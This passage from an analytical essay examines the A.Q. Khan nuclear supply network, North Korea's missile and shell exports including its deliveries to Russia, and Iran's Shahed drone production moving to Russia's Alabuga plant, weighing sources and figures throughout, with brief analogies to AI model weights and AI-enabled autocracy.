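| South Africa | Pipework to feed gas into the cascades and withdraw it, worth an estimated $33 million |
| South Korea and Japan | Machines for balancing and measuring components |
| Spain and Italy | Much of the equipment for a workshop in Libya |

Many of these firms did not know, or said they did not know, what they were making. SCOPE's managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Published figures for the firm's contract range from $3.5 million to $13 million. Malaysia had weak export controls, but South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to restrict nuclear exports. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership helped the network, because other members shipped goods to firms in these countries with hardly any checks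 on how the goods would finally be used.

The network never managed to make the steel rotors. Its South African partner tried and gave up, either over the price or because it couldn't get the steel. The network considered several other countries before deciding to make the rotors in Libya itself, in a plant code-named Workshop 1001. When inspectors arrived in the winter of 2003–04, they found components in unopened boxes and no rotating parts for the P-2. Dividing the order among many countries hid its purpose from most suppliers, but it didn't make the rotors, the hardest component, any easier to produce.

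### Who authorised the sales

Pakistan's official account is that Khan acted alone. In a televised confession on 4 February 2004, which the Acronym Institute quotes, he said the activities were "invariably initiated at my behest". Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest. The government allowed the IAEA to submit written questions but not to interview him.

Khan had told a different story two months earlier. On 10 December 2003, after a newspaper reported arrests at his laboratory, he wrote his wife a letter that Pollack quotes. In it he claimed that a top general had asked him to send drawings and components to Iran. He also wrote that another general had accepted $3 million from North Korea through him and then told him to supply the country with drawings and machines.

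Neither statement deserves much trust. Khan confessed while in custody and later said that the military had drafted the confession. He wrote the letter when he expected to be arrested, and included instructions for passing his version to friendly journalists. Pollack observes that Khan has since made nearly every possible claim about who was responsible, including that foreigners did it all.

The circumstantial evidence varies by customer and is most suggestive for North Korea. Khan probably sent some of the goods on aircraft belonging to the Pakistani air force or to companies connected with it, and the army was closely involved in his laboratory's missile purchases from North Korea. The IISS dossier says that policymakers were probably aware of the deal. Corera, who thinks that Khan was on the whole a lone actor, also believes that officials had a pretty good idea of it. But in 2000, after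 a foreign tip-off, Pakistani intelligence officers searched a plane bound for North Korea for irregular cargo. They found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. The search suggests that the government had not approved the shipment, although the army chief could have agreed to it without the intelligence service knowing.

For Iran, suspicion centres on General Mirza Aslam Beg, who became army chief in 1988 and wanted an alliance with Iran in defiance of the United States. Two American officials say he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Several sources report that Pakistani and Iranian leaders agreed in 1991 to trade nuclear technology for oil, but that Pakistan's president and prime minister then refused to carry out the agreement. Beg denies authorising any transfer. He could not have ordered the 1987 deal as army chief, and he had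 left office before the larger deal in 1993. The IISS dossier found no evidence that anyone gave Khan a clear order to supply Iran.

The case for government involvement is weakest for Libya. Most of the deliveries came after Musharraf had removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001, and most of the parts were made outside Pakistan. Pakistan was also a close partner of the United States after September 2001. The government would have had little reason to risk that relationship for $100 million, but that was a lot of money for Khan and a few dozen associates.

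The IISS dossier concludes that Khan acted both as a government representative and as an independent businessman, to degrees that varied by deal. It also distinguishes officials who knew about a sale, and so were complicit, from those who authorised it. This seems the best reading of incomplete evidence. It makes these cases less useful in Kroenig's statistics, at least for Libya, because a theory about governments' strategic choices cannot explain a sale that no government chose to make.

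### Who was in charge of Pakistan

Khan sold nuclear technology under Zia's military regime, the elected governments of Benazir Bhutto and Nawaz Sharif, and Musharraf's regime. He struck most of his deals during the eleven years of elected government between Zia's death in August 1988 and Musharraf's coup in October 1999.

But the elected leaders had little to do with nuclear policy. The army had dominated the programme since 1977, and the president, the army chief and the prime minister competed for power and undermined one another. Khan was safe as long as he kept advancing Pakistan's own bomb and did not alienate all three at once. Benazir Bhutto reportedly knew of nuclear discussions with Iran during both her terms, and two former officials say she told Beg and Iran's president that she did not approve. Yet the network made its second deal with Iran around the time she returned to office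 in 1993.

These facts make it hard to blame autocracy alone. The dictator Zia refused Iran's request, but he also let Khan run the laboratory with almost no supervision, and Iran later got its centrifuges from that laboratory. Musharraf, another military ruler, pushed Khan out after investigators reported that Khan owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in bank accounts. Oversight stayed weak under both dictators and elected governments, partly because of secrecy. Officials expected Khan to deceive foreign customs officers as part of his job, so they had no easy way to tell when he was deceiving them too.

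The second premise of the argument about an entrenched AI autocracy, a motive to share, therefore need not apply to the ruler. If an insider with access has the motive, the regime can lose control of a capability it had decided to keep.

### How the network ended

American and British intelligence began to target the network in the late 1990s, and by about 2000 they were reasonably sure that Khan was dealing with Libya. They considered but rejected covert action against the Malaysian factory. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and was slow to confront Musharraf over Khan, who was a national hero in Pakistan.

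The CIA also had a source inside the network, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production at SCOPE and whose father, Friedrich, was a long-standing associate of Khan's. Some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors say it formally began in 2003. Tinner says he falsified some components. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) makes the earlier dates less likely. It shows that in March 2002 he had SCOPE send its supplier drawings of 15 substandard aluminium tubes, which suggests he was still trying to make working centrifuges.

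In October 2003 the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy diverted a German ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed Malaysian-made parts for 1,000 centrifuges. They missed a container of Turkish-made components on the same ship, which sailed on to Libya. Libya reported the container's arrival in March 2004.

Libya had begun to change course before the seizure. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted sanctions lifted, and his officials had approached British intelligence in March 2003. But they were reluctant to admit how much they had bought until the seizure showed them that their supplier was compromised. Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December. Iran had also exposed Khan. After inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on its centrifuges, Iran explained in October that the contaminated equipment had come from Pakistan. In early 2004 the US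 secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned Musharraf that Washington was about to go public, and Khan was soon in custody.

Fitzpatrick told the US Congress that investigators had publicly identified about 40 people who had worked with Khan, but that only a handful were in prison by June 2007 and Pakistan had prosecuted no one.

### What remained

None of Khan's customers had built a nuclear weapon from his technology when the IISS published its dossier in 2007. Libya had been at least three or four years away from one when it gave up. Iran had benefited the most. When inspectors first saw its plant at Natanz in February 2003, a British member of the team recognised the centrifuges, down to the millimetre, as a model he had worked on at URENCO in the early 1970s. By November 2007 Iran had installed 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades of 164, almost six times as many centrifuges as it admitted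 buying from Khan. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have developed this ability without the network. The IISS says more cautiously that Khan's help allowed Iran to skip many steps of research.

North Korea's pursuit of centrifuges helped end a freeze on its plutonium programme before the machines had produced any known bomb material. The country had accepted the freeze in a 1994 agreement with the United States, which collapsed after Washington confronted it about enrichment in 2002. North Korea tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006. Four years later it showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant, with machines that resembled the P-2.

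Some of the network's goods have never turned up. At least a handful of P-2 demonstration machines disappeared from Dubai, and the IAEA found records of shipments that matched nothing in Libya or along the route. Members of the network spoke of a "fourth customer". Pollack suggests that this was India, because it is the only other country known to operate similar centrifuges, even though Pakistan had built its bomb to deter India. The resemblance could have a simpler cause, since Fitzpatrick notes that some South African firms and individuals supplied both countries, in some cases perhaps without knowing it.

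The designs are even harder to account for. Someone in Khan's Dubai office reportedly scanned the bomb plans and copied them onto computer disks. According to testimony at a German trial in 2006, Urs Tinner admitted keeping bomb plans from Tahir in his office and said he had given a copy to the IAEA. Two years later, the agency reported that members of the network had held weapon design information in electronic form, some of it more up to date than the uranium-casting document found in Iran. Swiss, American and IAEA investigators tried to establish whether the Tinners had passed the plans to anyone else, including terrorists. Seizing a computer that holds a file doesn't prove that no other copies exist, and the same would be true of stolen model weights.

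## North Korea's missile sales, from Scuds to the war in Ukraine

Pakistan's government blamed its nuclear exports on Khan, but North Korea's government has openly described selling missiles as state policy. Pollack's *Ballistic Trajectory* quotes a 1998 commentary in which North Korea's official news agency wrote that missile exports were "aimed at obtaining foreign money we need at present" and blamed American economic pressure for the shortage of foreign money. North Korea's sales are therefore better evidence than Khan's of how an autocratic government itself behaves as a supplier.

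### Copying the Scud

The Scud-B is a Soviet ballistic missile that carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres. The Soviet Union would not sell it to North Korea, and in 1978 China cancelled a missile that it had been designing partly for North Korean use. In *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK*, Bermudez (1999) writes that Egypt passed on a few of its own Soviet-made Scuds to North Korea in 1979 or 1980, though he relies heavily on interviews with unnamed officials. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones* dates this onward transfer to 1976.

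North Korean engineers used the Egyptian missiles as models and had working prototypes by early 1984. They launched six that year, and three failed. Iran, which was at war with Iraq, agreed in 1985 to help pay for the programme in return for technology and an option to buy the missiles. In June 1987 the two governments signed a $500 million arms deal that included 90 to 100 missiles. Iran fired about 77 of them in 52 days in early 1988, most of them at Baghdad. Egypt supported Iraq in that war but kept exchanging engineers and blueprints with North Korea.

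Around 1990 North Korea introduced a version of the Scud with a range of 500 kilometres, achieved mainly by using a lighter warhead and lighter steel. Iran bought it, and so did Syria, after failing to get a newer missile from the Soviet Union. The United Arab Emirates ordered 25 of the older type in 1989 but put them in storage because it disliked their quality.

Pollack lists seven buyers of complete missiles: Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan. The evidence is weaker for Egypt and Libya, where Bermudez found mainly transfers of parts and technology. The list includes both friends and enemies of the United States. From 1999 to 2002, North Korea also negotiated with Iraq, which Iran had attacked with North Korean missiles in 1988. This range of customers suggests that North Korea did not choose them by shared enemies.

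### Counting the deliveries

Pollack reconstructed the trade from annual reports by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The reports sort arms suppliers into six categories, such as Russia, China and "All Others", without naming North Korea. They give deliveries in four-year totals, mostly rounded to the nearest ten. From 1987, North Korea appears to have been the only country in "All Others" that exported surface-to-surface missiles, so Pollack attributed that category's missiles to it.

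He worked out deliveries for most individual years by comparing overlapping reports. For example, the total for 1988–91 minus the total for 1987–90 equals deliveries in 1991 minus deliveries in 1987. Several such differences, combined with years in which nothing was delivered, narrow down when the missiles arrived.

By this method, developing countries received about 1,200 ballistic missiles between 1987 and 2009. North Korea supplied roughly 500 of them, or more than 40%. Over 80% of the North Korean missiles arrived before 1994. From 1994 through 2009, developing countries received far fewer missiles, and North Korea supplied almost two-thirds of them, or about 80 to 100.

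The rounding matters little for the large early totals but a good deal for the later ones. The Congressional Research Service also warns that its missile figures are estimates from sources of uneven accuracy, and some deliveries must have escaped notice. For instance, the data show no deliveries of complete North Korean missiles to the Middle East from 1994 to 1998, but in 2000 the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il told South Korean journalists that his country had been selling rockets to Syria and Iran. The overall scale seems about right. Bermudez estimated that North Korea had exported 300 to 500 Scud-type missiles by the end of 1999, and South Korea's defence ministry gave a figure of about 400, including components, in 2003. These estimates may rely on some of the same intelligence, so their agreement is only modest support for that scale.

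### What the missiles earned

Bermudez reports a price of $1.5 million to $2 million for each Scud-type missile. Multiplying this by Pollack's delivery figures gives a rough estimate of North Korea's income from complete missiles.

| Period | Complete missiles delivered | Average per year | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | About 400 | 57 | $86–114 million |
| 1994–2009 | About 80–100 | 5–6 | $8–13 million |

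Public claims have been far higher. Ko Young-hwan, a defector from North Korea's foreign ministry, told a US Senate committee in 1997 that missile sales brought in about $1 billion a year. At $2 million each, North Korea would have had to sell 500 missiles a year, as many as it delivered in the whole 23 years and more than four times the highest production rate Bermudez estimates, eight to ten a month. Even at $6 million each, the reported asking price in 1999 for a much larger missile, it would have had to export about 167 a year.

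The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported in 2003 that North Korea had exported $580 million worth of missiles to the Middle East in 2001 alone. That would be 290 missiles at the higher Scud price. Four years before that report, Bermudez had given the same figure for 250 missiles and related technology over the six years from 1987 to 1992. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have mistaken the old six-year total for sales in 2001. Spread over six years, $580 million comes to $97 million a year, close to the figure in the table.

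The table leaves out launchers, parts, training and factories, which could be worth more than the missiles. In the 1987 deal with Iran, 100 missiles at $2 million each would account for only $200 million of the $500 million. The Emirates' 25 missiles would have cost at most $50 million out of a $160 million contract that also covered artillery and ammunition. If other goods and services typically doubled or tripled the bill, North Korea could have earned $200 million to $300 million in a good year before 1994. Claims of a few hundred million dollars a year are therefore plausible for that period, but a steady $1 billion is not. Earning $580 million in 2001 would have required an enormous trade in parts that left little trace.

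In July 2000 North Korea offered to stop exporting missile technology in exchange for $1 billion a year. That figure is an unreliable guide to its earnings from the exports, because it was an opening demand in a negotiation and North Korea had reason to exaggerate what it would be giving up.

### From missiles to factories

By the late 1990s North Korea was selling mainly parts, materials and production equipment. In June 1999 Indian officials stopped a North Korean ship, the Kuwolsan, carrying what one of them described as an entire assembly line for Scuds. The crates, labelled as water-refining equipment, held machine tools, sheet metal for rocket bodies, test instruments and engineering drawings. American intelligence officials said the shipment was going to Libya. According to 38 North's *North Korea’s Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market*, also by Pollack, five of the seven buyers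 of complete missiles mostly moved on to buying missile factories and supplies for those factories. The exceptions were Yemen and the United Arab Emirates.

The most important of these production transfers involved the Nodong missile, which North Korea began developing in 1988 by scaling up the Scud, with help from Russian engineers. It can carry a warhead of about a tonne more than 1,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Japan. Bermudez thinks its designers intended it to carry a first-generation nuclear weapon.

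North Korea tested the Nodong missile in May 1993, with Iranian and Pakistani specialists apparently watching. Customers carried out the next three flights. Pakistan launched one in April 1998 under the name Ghauri and said it had designed the missile itself, although Bermudez identifies it as a Nodong built in North Korea. Iran launched its version, the Shahab-3, that July, and it exploded after about 100 seconds. Pakistan flew another in April 1999. Iran was unhappy with the missile's quality and appears to have replaced some of the missile's systems with Russian technology, so the Shahab-3 gradually became a different weapon from the one North Korea had sold.

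North Korea seems to have benefited from its customers' work. Bermudez believes North Korean observers attended both 1998 launches, which would have given North Korea flight results without a test on its own territory. In 2005 an unnamed American official told Time that Iran might be sending North Korea data from its missile tests. In 2010 North Korea paraded a Nodong with a nose cone that looked like one Iran had already displayed.

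Some recipients then offered missiles to others. Khan's laboratory, which had received Pakistan's Nodongs, was marketing missiles based on them as early as 1999, though it is not known to have sold any. Iran began offering a missile for export. Syria is accused of giving Hezbollah an advanced type of Scud. If it did, a weapon derived from a Soviet design reached an armed group by way of Egypt, North Korea and Syria, though Moscow had agreed only to the transfer to Egypt.

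### Pakistan's centrifuges and Syria's reactor

Pakistan obtained its Nodongs after Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993. She denied at the time that she had gone for missiles but admitted in 2004 that Pakistan had acquired missile technology as a result. A North Korean delegation settled the terms in late 1995. Bermudez estimates that Pakistan ordered 12 to 25 missiles, at least one launcher, and key components, most of which reached Khan's laboratory in the spring of 1996.

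Pakistan's claim that it paid in cash is disputed. In October 2002 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Pakistan supplied equipment for North Korea's nuclear programme, apparently in a barter for missiles that began around 1997. The dates partly support each account. The main delivery came about a year before the reported barter, so Pakistan could have paid for it in cash. But North Korea reportedly sent more Nodong components between January 1997 and March 1998, during the reported barter.

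Khan's role makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. His laboratory received the missiles and also had the centrifuges, so he could have added nuclear equipment to a cash deal, with or without his government's approval. American sanctions on the laboratory don't settle whether he did, because Washington imposed them over missiles. The evidence shows at most that the missile trade gave North Korea regular access to the one organisation in Pakistan that could supply centrifuges.

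North Korea later supplied its own nuclear technology to Syria, a missile customer since 1991. In April 2008, American intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped Syria build a hidden plutonium reactor. They dated the start of the project to 1997. Israel had destroyed the reactor in an air strike in 2007. Pollack observes that North Korea's nuclear trade seemed to follow channels similar to those of its arms trade.

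Kroenig's definition of sensitive nuclear assistance excludes reactors, but few civilian purposes would explain a plutonium reactor that Syria had worked so hard to hide. The transfer is a serious counterexample to the idea that governments freely sell only conventional weapons. Syria was too far away to threaten North Korea and shared its hostility to the United States, so Kroenig's theory can explain the transfer about as well as a financial motive can. North Korea is not known to have sold anyone a finished nuclear weapon.

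### Why the sales shrank

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to stop suspicious shipments, in 2003, a decade after North Korea's sales of complete missiles had collapsed. Pollack found no meaningful change in deliveries after the initiative began. American officials have nonetheless given interdiction much of the credit for the decline, and in 2005 the State Department endorsed a claim that the initiative had significantly reduced North Korea's missile trade. The UN Security Council imposed its first arms embargo on North Korea in 2006 and banned all its arms exports in 2009, also far too late to explain the decline.

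Pollack argues that demand dried up instead. Iran's war with Iraq ended in 1988. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scuds did nothing to prevent its defeat, while American aircraft and cruise missiles impressed armies across the region. The smaller buyers had all the ballistic missiles they wanted, and the more capable ones were learning to make their own. North Korea had helped reduce demand for its missiles by selling the equipment to produce them. A seller concerned mainly with long-term income would not have sold that equipment, but North Korea needed money quickly and may have expected customers to get help elsewhere if it refused.

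American pressure on buyers also worked in some cases. In late 2002 Spanish warships stopped a North Korean freighter, the So San, carrying 15 Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the ship go because it had no legal authority to seize the cargo and Yemen was a partner against terrorism. In return, Yemen promised to buy no more. Libya gave up its longer-range missiles along with its nuclear programme in 2003, and Pakistan had already removed Khan from the laboratory that dealt with North Korea.

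Sanctions may have done more to keep the trade small than to shrink it. Governments intercepted at least four North Korean arms shipments in the second half of 2009 and found tank parts, protective suits and other conventional equipment, but no ballistic missiles. By then North Korea worked mainly with Iran and Syria, which needed better missiles to get past American and Israeli defences. It had also signed an arms production agreement with Burma in 2008, so it was still looking for new partners.

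### Missiles and shells for Russia

The trade recovered when Russia, a much larger buyer, ran short of ammunition for its war in Ukraine. North Korea began sending it arms in 2023. The most detailed account is *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven countries that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan. It reports that North Korea delivered at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia in 2024, about as many as Pollack's data show it selling to the developing world between 1994 and 2009.

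Russian ships also carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea that year, in 49 voyages. The Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public information, estimated a lower total of 4.2 to 5.8 million for the longer period from August 2023 to March 2025. It counted only the two most common calibres, which explains part of the gap. By March 2026, according to South Korean military intelligence figures in Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (2026), the total had reached about 33,000 containers of military supplies, enough to hold more than 15 million large shells.

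Most of MSMT's figures come from one unnamed member government, and all of its members oppose Russia's war. The evidence for the missiles is stronger because it includes wreckage. In 2024, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of five missiles in Ukraine and identified them as North Korean models known abroad as the KN-23 and KN-24. One had parts stamped "113", which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. If so, Russia fired it within months of its manufacture, and North Korea was not just supplying old stock.

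The shells have probably been worth more than the missiles. At the old Scud price, 100 missiles would cost $150 million to $200 million. Even at an implausibly low $100 a round, 4.2 million shells would come to $420 million. MSMT does not say how much Russia paid in money, but it lists a good deal of payment in kind:

- **Air defence and jamming equipment.** Russia sent at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, along with other short-range systems.
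- **Oil.** North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels from a Russian port between March and October 2024, according to the Open Source Centre and the BBC. The UN limit is 500,000 barrels a year.
- **Banking.** Russia let North Korean banks make payments through rouble accounts in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia.
- **Military experience.** Russia trained some of the more than 11,000 North Korean troops who went to fight for it in late 2024.
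- **Missile data.** Russia reported back on how the missiles performed, which helped North Korea to improve their guidance.

The missile data may prove the most lasting of these benefits. North Korea launched about 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025, all in tests. In one year, Russia fired 100 more at defended targets in Ukraine and gave North Korea the results. North Korea can also use the improved guidance in its own arsenal and in missiles it sells to later customers.

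Russia also provides jobs. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) cites an MSMT estimate that up to 25,000 North Koreans work in the Russian drone industry.

### The end of the UN panel

Russia voted in 2009 for the Security Council resolution that banned North Korean arms exports. The resolution also set up a Panel of Experts to monitor the sanctions, which published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In March 2024, after the panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms deliveries to Russia, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In April, shortly before the panel closed, three of its experts travelled to Ukraine and found that a missile that had struck Kharkiv was North Korean.

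The eleven countries formed MSMT that October to continue the panel's work. In a letter to the Security Council, MSMT (2025) acknowledged that it does not replace the panel. It can publish similar information, and it gave 35 countries a chance to respond before it released *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). But it does not speak for the United Nations, and its findings are easier to dismiss because its members are American allies. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea calls it a "ghost group".

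The veto matters for attribution as well as for sanctions. Iran and Syria could only hide their purchases from North Korea, whereas Russia, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could abolish the body that was looking for such purchases.

### The reported halt

On 26 November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that North Korea had temporarily stopped sending Russia KN-23 missiles and artillery shells. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia* (2026), the agency traced the halt to a remark by Andrey Rudenko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, who had reportedly said that Moscow would help reduce tension between the two Koreas. North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, then demanded an explanation and announced the suspension in October. The agency added that North Korea was in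 no hurry to meet a Russian request to raise its force in Russia from about 8,500 troops to 50,000.

Reuters could not verify the report or find public statements by either official that matched it. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing a quarrel between its enemies. Relations had not broken down, since Vladimir Putin had received one of Kim Jong Un's closest aides at the Kremlin the week before. Ukraine's president said Russia had fired KN-23s as recently as 7 November, but those missiles could have come from earlier deliveries.

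If the halt is real, North Korea has leverage over Russia that Iran gave up when it licensed the Shahed. The deliveries MSMT describes are finished missiles and shells, so Russia has to keep ordering more. North Korea lost that leverage over Iran and Pakistan in the 1990s by teaching them to build their own missiles.

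## Iran's drones in Russia, and what came back

Iran had plenty of leverage when Russia sought its drones in 2022, because Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and soon needed far more drones than its own factories could make. According to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a study based largely on satellite images, Russian officials visited Iran several times that year to inspect the Shahed drones before the two governments agreed on the first deliveries.

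The Shahed-136 suited Russia because it is fairly cheap and can reach any city in Ukraine. CSIS puts its range at more than 2,000 kilometres. The Jerusalem Post's *New Russia-developed drones requested by Tehran during war with Israel, US* gives the top speed of the first Russian version as only 185 kilometres per hour, so defenders can shoot down most of the drones they detect. Russia therefore needed large numbers to get enough through. Published figures for the warhead range from 20 to 90 kilograms, perhaps because Russia has fitted several kinds.

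### From finished drones to a Russian factory

Iran began by sending Russia drones, some of them in pieces for Russian workers to assemble. By early 2023 the two governments had agreed on a much larger deal. *Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*, a CNN report by Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues, describes a $1.75 billion contract under which Russia would make the drones itself and have 6,000 of them by September 2025. The site was the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, an industrial park near the town of Yelabuga, more than 1,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. According to CSIS, the plan moved the work to Russia in stages.

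| Planned number | Made in Russia | Still supplied by Iran |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | At most the final assembly | The drones themselves |
| About 1,300 | Airframes | Most major components |
| About 4,000 | Airframes and major components | Designs, advice and any remaining parts |

By July 2023, Iran had reportedly delivered the first 600, and Russia had built another 300 around its own airframes.

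Iran also gave Russia what it needed to make the drones on its own. *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Lamson and Notte, 2025), a paper for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says that Iran transferred all the necessary machinery, production lines and assembly lines, either fully or in part. Iran also sent advisers and trained Russian staff. The contract price seems to include this help. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that Russia paid an average of $200,000 per drone in 2022. At that price, 6,000 drones would have cost $1.2 billion, so the other $550 million or so presumably paid for the equipment, the training and the right to build the drone.

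Russia moved quickly by taking over two large halls that builders had already started for another project, and CSIS thinks regular production was under way by September 2023. Alabuga completed the 6,000 drones about a year early. By early 2026 the drone complex had grown from two buildings to as many as 116. CSIS counts room for about 20,000 workers in the housing blocks that serve the drone factory, while All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026) puts Alabuga's total housing capacity at 71,000.

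The plant's output is less clear. Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN in 2025 that it was making more than 5,500 drones a month, but Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* gives an estimate of 2,700 a month for all of Russian industry in mid-2025. The higher figure may include decoys, which Russia builds without explosives. CSIS repeated the 5,500 figure in 2026, probably from Ukraine's 2025 estimate, and warned that satellite images cannot confirm production rates. All Eyes on Wagner counts more than 6,000 drone attacks a month in the second half of 2025, which Russia could hardly have sustained on 2,700 drones a month unless decoys or other models made up the difference. Even at the lower rate, Russia would build all the drones covered by the contract in about ten weeks.

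The same Ukrainian source said the cost per drone had fallen to about $70,000 by 2025. The $200,000 was a price that presumably included Iran's profit, while the $70,000 seems to be what a drone costs Russia to make, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. If both are about right, Russia saves $130,000 on each drone and would recover the $1.75 billion after about 13,500 drones. Making that many would take two and a half months at the higher estimate of output, or five months at the lower one.

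Analysts and intelligence officials told CNN that 90% of the production stages now take place in Russia, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the parts are Russian. Alabuga's chief executive, Timur Shagivaleev, says the plant makes engines from aluminium bars, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026) lists engines, fuel pumps, navigation systems and semiconductors among the components that Russia still buys from Western and Chinese suppliers. Russia stopped depending on Iran partly by relying more on China. Lamson and Notte report that newer drones have Chinese engines and flight controllers, and that Russia replaced an American chip in the antenna with one from Beijing.

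### How Iran lost its hold

Lamson and Notte judge that Russia's reliance on Iran peaked in late 2022 and 2023. From the autumn of 2023, Ukraine found more and more Russian-made parts in Shahed wreckage. Russia also improved the drone's resistance to jamming, tried different warheads, and later added cameras and Chinese radio modems so that an operator could steer it into a moving target. It has put anti-aircraft missiles on some Shaheds to threaten the helicopters and jets that hunt them.

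A Western intelligence official told CNN that Iran had at first welcomed local production, but that the upgrades seemed to surprise it. Iranian authorities and companies complained that Alabuga had missed some payments, partly because of sanctions on Russia, according to the official. One of the companies was Sahara Thunder, which had handled the drone sales. The official said Iran was also frustrated by delays in getting aeronautical technology that Moscow had promised. CNN could not verify the missed payments, and Western governments have an interest in publicising a rift between Russia and Iran. But Ali Akbar Dareini, an analyst at the research arm of the Iranian president's office, told CNN under his own name that the Russians want "to get more and give less". He thought the same was true of Iran, and said Iran had not provided its technology for free.

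Iran received a good deal of military help from Russia. Lamson and Notte list training aircraft, armoured vehicles and satellite launches, as well as reported deliveries of jamming equipment. Russia had also agreed to provide Su-35 fighter jets, but that deal had still not gone through by August 2026, according to Long War Journal's *Russia helps Iran sharpen its sword* (2026). Once Russia could make the drones itself, Iran could no longer withhold deliveries until the jets arrived.

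Iran kept some leverage for a while because it had a newer model, the jet-powered Shahed-238. Russia reportedly began building it in early 2025 as the Geran-3, and Lamson and Notte expected Russia to need Iranian designs, training and components at first. Some trade in parts for the older drone also continued. *Long Overlooked, Caspian Sea Provides Strategic Trade Route to Iran* (Kulish, MacFarquhar and Barnes, 2026) reports that Ukraine said in August 2025 that it had sunk a Russian company's ship carrying Shahed components from Iran. But by September 2026 Russia was using two newer jet drones, the Geran-4 and the Geran-5. The Geran-5 flies at up to 600 kilometres per hour, more than three times as fast as the first Geran, and looks more like a cruise missile than a Shahed. Iran had asked Russia for these newer drones earlier that year.

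Iran may have lost less than all this suggests. Israel bombed some of Iran's drone factories in June 2025, but by then a much larger factory was building the same drone in Russia, which Israel was very unlikely to attack. David Albright, who also studied the Khan network, told CNN that Russia might resupply Iran with improved Shaheds, and that Iran could then copy the improvements or receive the technology for them. A government that expects to lose its factories in a war has a reason to let an ally build its weapons, even if it gives up control of the design.

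### What Russia sent back

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within weeks there were reports that Russia was sending drones to Iran. The evidence for these shipments is much weaker than the evidence for Iran's deliveries to Russia, which left wreckage across Ukraine. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) draws on Conflict Armament Research's field work there.

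The best physical evidence of Russian help to Iran is the Russian Kometa unit found in the drone that struck the British air base in Cyprus. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, called the find a confirmed fact, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Iran may have used weapons with US components* (2026). Cyprus Mail dates the strike to Monday 2 March, two days after the war began, but Judah and colleagues report that Russia and Iran started discussing drone deliveries only after the war broke out. The unit had therefore almost certainly left Russia before those talks, so it cannot confirm the shipments that officials described later. It suggests that Russian parts were going into Iranian drones in peacetime, but it does not show who sent them.

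Officials have spoken openly about training and advice. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, accused Russia of sharing "tactics, training, and tech" with Iran and said this had begun before the war.

The claim that Russia sent complete drones rests mostly on anonymous sources. On 25 March the Financial Times, citing Western intelligence, reported that Russia had begun a phased shipment of drones, food and medicine early in the month. Two days later, officials told the Associated Press (2026) about a shipment but could not say how many drones it included. One thought the drones might be in lorries that Russia said were carrying humanitarian aid through Azerbaijan. Officials who spoke to the New York Times said only that their agencies believed Russia was preparing to deliver drones. The three reports appeared within days of one another and may all draw on the same intelligence, so they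 are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, went further, telling CNN it was "100% facts" that Iran had attacked American bases with Russian-made Shaheds. His word alone isn't enough to establish this, because Ukraine would benefit if Washington saw Russia as its enemy in the Middle East. In August the Long War Journal was still writing that Russia was "possibly" sending entire drones.

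The case that Russia sent components during the war is somewhat stronger. In May, American officials told Kulish and colleagues that Russia was shipping drone components to Iran across the Caspian Sea. In August, NBC News described a European government document that, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia supplying Iran with drone components, ammunition amid war with US* (2026), said more than two dozen ships had carried drone components, ammunition and TNT by this route. The ships belonged to MG-FLOT, a Russian company that had carried Iranian drones in the other direction since 2022. A Western official verified the document for NBC, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind it. Raufoglu (2026), in *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?*, points out that grain and other ordinary goods also cross the Caspian, and that the contents of individual shipments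 are largely unknown.

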